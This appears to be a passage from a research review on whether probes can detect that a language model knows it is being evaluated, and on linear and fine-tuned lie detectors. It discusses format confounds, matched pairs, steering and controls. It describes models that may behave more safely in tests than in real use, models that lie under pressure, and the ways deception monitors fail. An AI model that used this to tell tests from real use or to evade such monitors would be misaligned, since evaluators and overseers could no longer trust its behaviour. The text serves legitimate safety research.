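Devbunova selected ShareGPT messages to match the benchmark questions in length, with 1,076 prompts in each set, then trained a standard probe to separate only these two sets, in which format and context go together. Devbunova also trained a paired probe on all four sets, so that format alone no longer predicted the label. Both probes used Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

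| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | Test | Conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | Real use | Conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten users' messages | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting users' messages as benchmark questions raised the share that the standard probe classified as tests from 0% to 94.5%. This increase is 96% of the difference between ordinary user messages and real benchmark questions, so format explains nearly all of what this probe detected. The result was almost the same at every layer Devbunova reports.

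DeepSeek's writing style does not seem to be the cause. When DeepSeek rewrote the messages in an academic tone without changing their structure, the standard probe classified almost none of them as tests. DeepSeek had at first filled in answers to some of its multiple-choice questions. Removing those answers raised the share classified as tests from 55–70% to about 95%, so the original figures had understated the effect.

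Devbunova concludes from the paired probe's success that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts it. But the held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues and benchmark questions without learning anything that tests have in common. Testing it on prompts from new sources would help distinguish these explanations.

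The labels are also debatable, because Devbunova assigns them by where a prompt came from, while the model receives only the text. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so a probe that classifies it as ordinary conversation may be correct. Likewise, a user's question with four lettered options does look like a test. Devbunova calls the dialogue set an approximation and does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

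The experiment also doesn't apply directly to the probe of Nguyen and colleagues, whose training pairs had the same format. Nayan and colleagues come closer to testing that probe. They built directions from contrasting prompts in ten Gemma models and scored them on Devbunova's four sets. The best-layer AUROC averaged 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the same models on SAD, so breaking the link with format weakened these probes only slightly.

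This comparison again depends on choosing the best layer separately for each dataset. In the instruction-trained Gemma 3 12B, the best layer was 16 for SAD and 47 for Devbunova's prompts. If the model had one stable representation of tests, we might expect the same layer to work for both.

Format had a much larger effect on the models' answers when they were asked whether a prompt was a test. Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.644 on Needham and colleagues' chat transcripts but 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts. It classified nearly all the benchmark-format prompts as tests, including the rewritten user messages. No open model that Nayan and colleagues tested scored above 0.622 on this dataset.

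### Pairs matched in style, length and topic

The August 2026 study by Heidari and colleagues uses only 16 training pairs but controls them more tightly. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task and match in style, length and topic. One tells the model it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe direction is the average difference in last-token activations between the two prompts.

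Heidari and colleagues tested the directions in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 100 from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. At the best layer, the directions had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed close to 0.5.

Because the training pairs match so closely, differences in length or layout are unlikely to have produced the direction. But the test prompts from MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, and a direction learned from matched pairs can still respond to those differences. For example, mentioning an evaluator might activate a representation of formal or professional settings, which are common in MASK.

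Random directions are a weak control for this, since few correspond to anything meaningful. A stronger control would use directions from other matched pairs, such as a formal and an informal speaker, or a manager and a friend. If these directions separated MASK from WildChat equally well, we could learn little about tests from the AUROC of 0.7.

In Nemotron, the largest of the six models, the signal at the last token appeared only in the earliest layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead, the middle layers separated the prompts in the wrong direction, with an AUROC of about 0.3. They conclude that the sign of the separation depends on the benchmark.

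The matched pairs make it more plausible that these models represent something about evaluators, and that this representation responds differently to benchmark prompts and users' prompts. They do not contradict Devbunova's finding, which concerned a probe trained on unmatched prompts. Nobody has yet tested these 16-pair directions on prompts that also match in format and topic, so it is unknown how much of the 0.7 comes from test context.

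### Does the representation change behaviour?

Nayan and colleagues steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by adding the probe direction at a single layer. This changed the AUROC of the models' transcript labels by at most 0.017. A probe can therefore separate prompts fairly well along a direction that has almost no effect when added at one layer.

They tested several layers at once only in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the direction at layers 4, 9 and 15 lowered the AUROC of its labels from 0.676 to 0.552, while adding a random direction gave 0.685. The stronger effect could come from using three layers or from the model. Testing both methods in all four models would show which.

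Steering in the opposite direction, away from "evaluation", lowered the AUROC to 0.601, but random steering of the same strength lowered it almost as much, to 0.608. Some of the drop therefore seems to come from disturbing the activations in any direction.

Labelling transcripts is also very different from the behaviour that worries safety researchers, which is a model acting more safely in tests than in use. On 200 harmful requests, steering towards "evaluation" at the three layers raised the rate of harmful answers by 7.5 percentage points (15 requests), while random steering lowered it by 2.5 points. If the direction represents tests, steering towards it had the opposite effect to the one researchers fear.

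Nayan and colleagues also tested changes to the wording of harmful requests, leaving the activations alone. Across 35 models, an average of 18.0% of the original requests succeeded. This fell to 13.2% with a mention of a grader in the prompt and to 12.2% with a statement that the situation was real. Both additions made the models more cautious, so added emphasis could explain the drop just as well as a belief about being tested could.

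Heidari and colleagues checked whether models mention being in a test. They gave each of the six models 1,000 MASK prompts, collected three responses to each, and had a language model score the responses from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its answer because of the test). In every model, at least 93.9% of responses scored 0. The probe's score for a prompt correlated only weakly with these scores. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

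Yet steering towards the evaluation side of the direction raised the scores, by at most about 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. Strong steering along a direction can therefore change what a model writes, even if the direction's natural variation predicts almost nothing.

This behaviour is difficult to measure. On the stricter scale, the judge found signs of awareness in 3% to 6% of responses from Olmo models that had gone through instruction training or later stages. With a looser scoring prompt and a scale from 0 to 100, the same judge found them in 57% to 67%. Heidari and colleagues read 80 responses that scored 0 on the strict scale and at least 75 on the loose one. Only four mentioned a test, and most of the others discussed the role the prompt had assigned, so the strict scale seems more accurate.

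### Lie detectors

Lie detection raises the same questions, because researchers must obtain lies to train a detector on. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used two simple constructed datasets in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other contains responses to short role-playing scenarios.

The probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on test sets in which Llama 3.3 70B deceived more elaborately, such as by concealing insider trading. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. A probe trained on simple synthetic data can therefore work on richer scenarios.

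Those scenarios were still written tests, and Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified all the insider-trading prompts as test-like. Real use also has a different mix of honest and deceptive responses. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, 100,000 responses would contain 100 deceptive ones, and the detector would catch 95 to 99 of them. It would also raise about 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the detector's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

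*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* attributes 70.6% of the variation in deception probes' performance to the choice of instruction pair used to train them. A single improved probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact raised it by 0.108. A high score on one collection of lies may therefore reflect how well the training instructions match those lies.

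### Training on a model's own lies

One possible reason lie detectors fail on new lies is that people or other models wrote the lies used to train them. A detector trained this way may learn features that are absent when the model under study lies. Hopkins and colleagues tested this explanation in August 2026 by training detectors on lies that the models themselves produced.

To build the dataset, researchers asked a model a question neutrally to record what it appeared to believe, then asked again under pressure, such as in a role that required protecting a company's reputation. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a candidate lie. GPT-5 then checked the candidates against the known facts and changed about a quarter of the original labels. The dataset covers 12 kinds of setting and has about 200,000 examples from eight model families.

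In their main experiment, Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied in a transcript. The training data covered half the types of lie, and the tests covered all of them. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types seen in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

The detectors still generalised poorly when the model's own lies were used instead of constructed ones, so a mismatch between the two can't be the only cause. A detector trained on models that denied being able to handle ASCII text also worked on models that hid their skill at chess, and in both cases the models claimed they couldn't do something. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. This pattern suggests that the detectors generalised poorly because they learned what each type of lie looks like on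 the surface.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. If a fraction e of the labels in each class were wrong at random, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 1 − e. The score of 0.95 on familiar types suggests that at most about 5% of those labels are randomly wrong, which is too few to explain the scores of 0.70 to 0.75 on new types unless their labels are much noisier. Systematic errors are more worrying, because a detector can learn the judge's mistakes on familiar types and then fail on new ones. Hopkins and colleagues also note that a model playing a role may not be lying in the ordinary sense.

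Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted linear probes to the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model, while Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models to give an answer. The test sets, types of lie and labelling methods also differed, so the gap between 0.70–0.75 and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 0.96–0.999 doesn't show that constructed lies make better training data.

Neither study used natural lies. The Gemma models wrote their own lies, but only in situations researchers had designed to elicit them. A direct comparison would require training three detectors of the same kind, one each on constructed, elicited and natural lies, with equal numbers of lies, then testing them on the same new cases. The natural lies would be the hardest to collect, because researchers would need evidence of what the model believed during an ordinary conversation.

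### Controls for comparing tests with real use

These studies use four main controls, each of which leaves some explanations open.

| Control | What it helps rule out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | A direction based on length, topic or style | The test prompts may still differ in these ways |
| Format swaps | A probe that detects only layout | Rewriting can add or remove other cues |
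| Held-out sources | A probe that recognises a familiar dataset | New sources may share the same surface cues |
| Real conversation logs | Cues peculiar to invented user prompts | Logs and benchmarks differ in many other ways |

Testing a probe on prompts from a new source is a stronger control than testing it on new prompts from the same source. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on some SAD prompts and tested it on reworded versions of others. Its AUROC stayed above 0.98, even when the model's own answers fell below chance. The probe could therefore still distinguish SAD's two kinds of prompt after rewording, but it could have been relying on features of SAD that other tests lack.

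Even logs of real prompts need careful interpretation. Nguyen and colleagues took their "real" prompts from WildChat, which consists of users' messages, and Alpaca, a collection of short instructions written largely by a language model. Heidari and colleagues excluded WildChat prompts that were not in English or that came with system messages, which makes their sample tidier than real use. Some users also paste in exam questions, and the text doesn't show whether they want an answer or are testing the model.

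If the data include a model's replies, researchers should also check which model wrote them. *EvalDetectBench* identifies the generating model as a confound. If one model wrote most of the test transcripts and another wrote most of the real ones, a classifier could separate them by recognising which model wrote each one.

A stricter experiment would combine the four controls. Researchers could take messages from conversation logs and questions from several benchmarks, write each in both conversational and benchmark format, and match the sets by length and topic. They would choose the probe's layer using some sources and test it on others. They would run steering experiments on the same models throughout, with random directions and directions from unrelated matched pairs for comparison.

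Real messages can also serve as test prompts. If testers replay a user's message with the same conversation history and system prompt, the model receives the same input as in real use, so it cannot distinguish the test from real use. This works well for common requests, but the situations that matter most for safety may be too rare to appear in any log, and researchers still have to write prompts for those.
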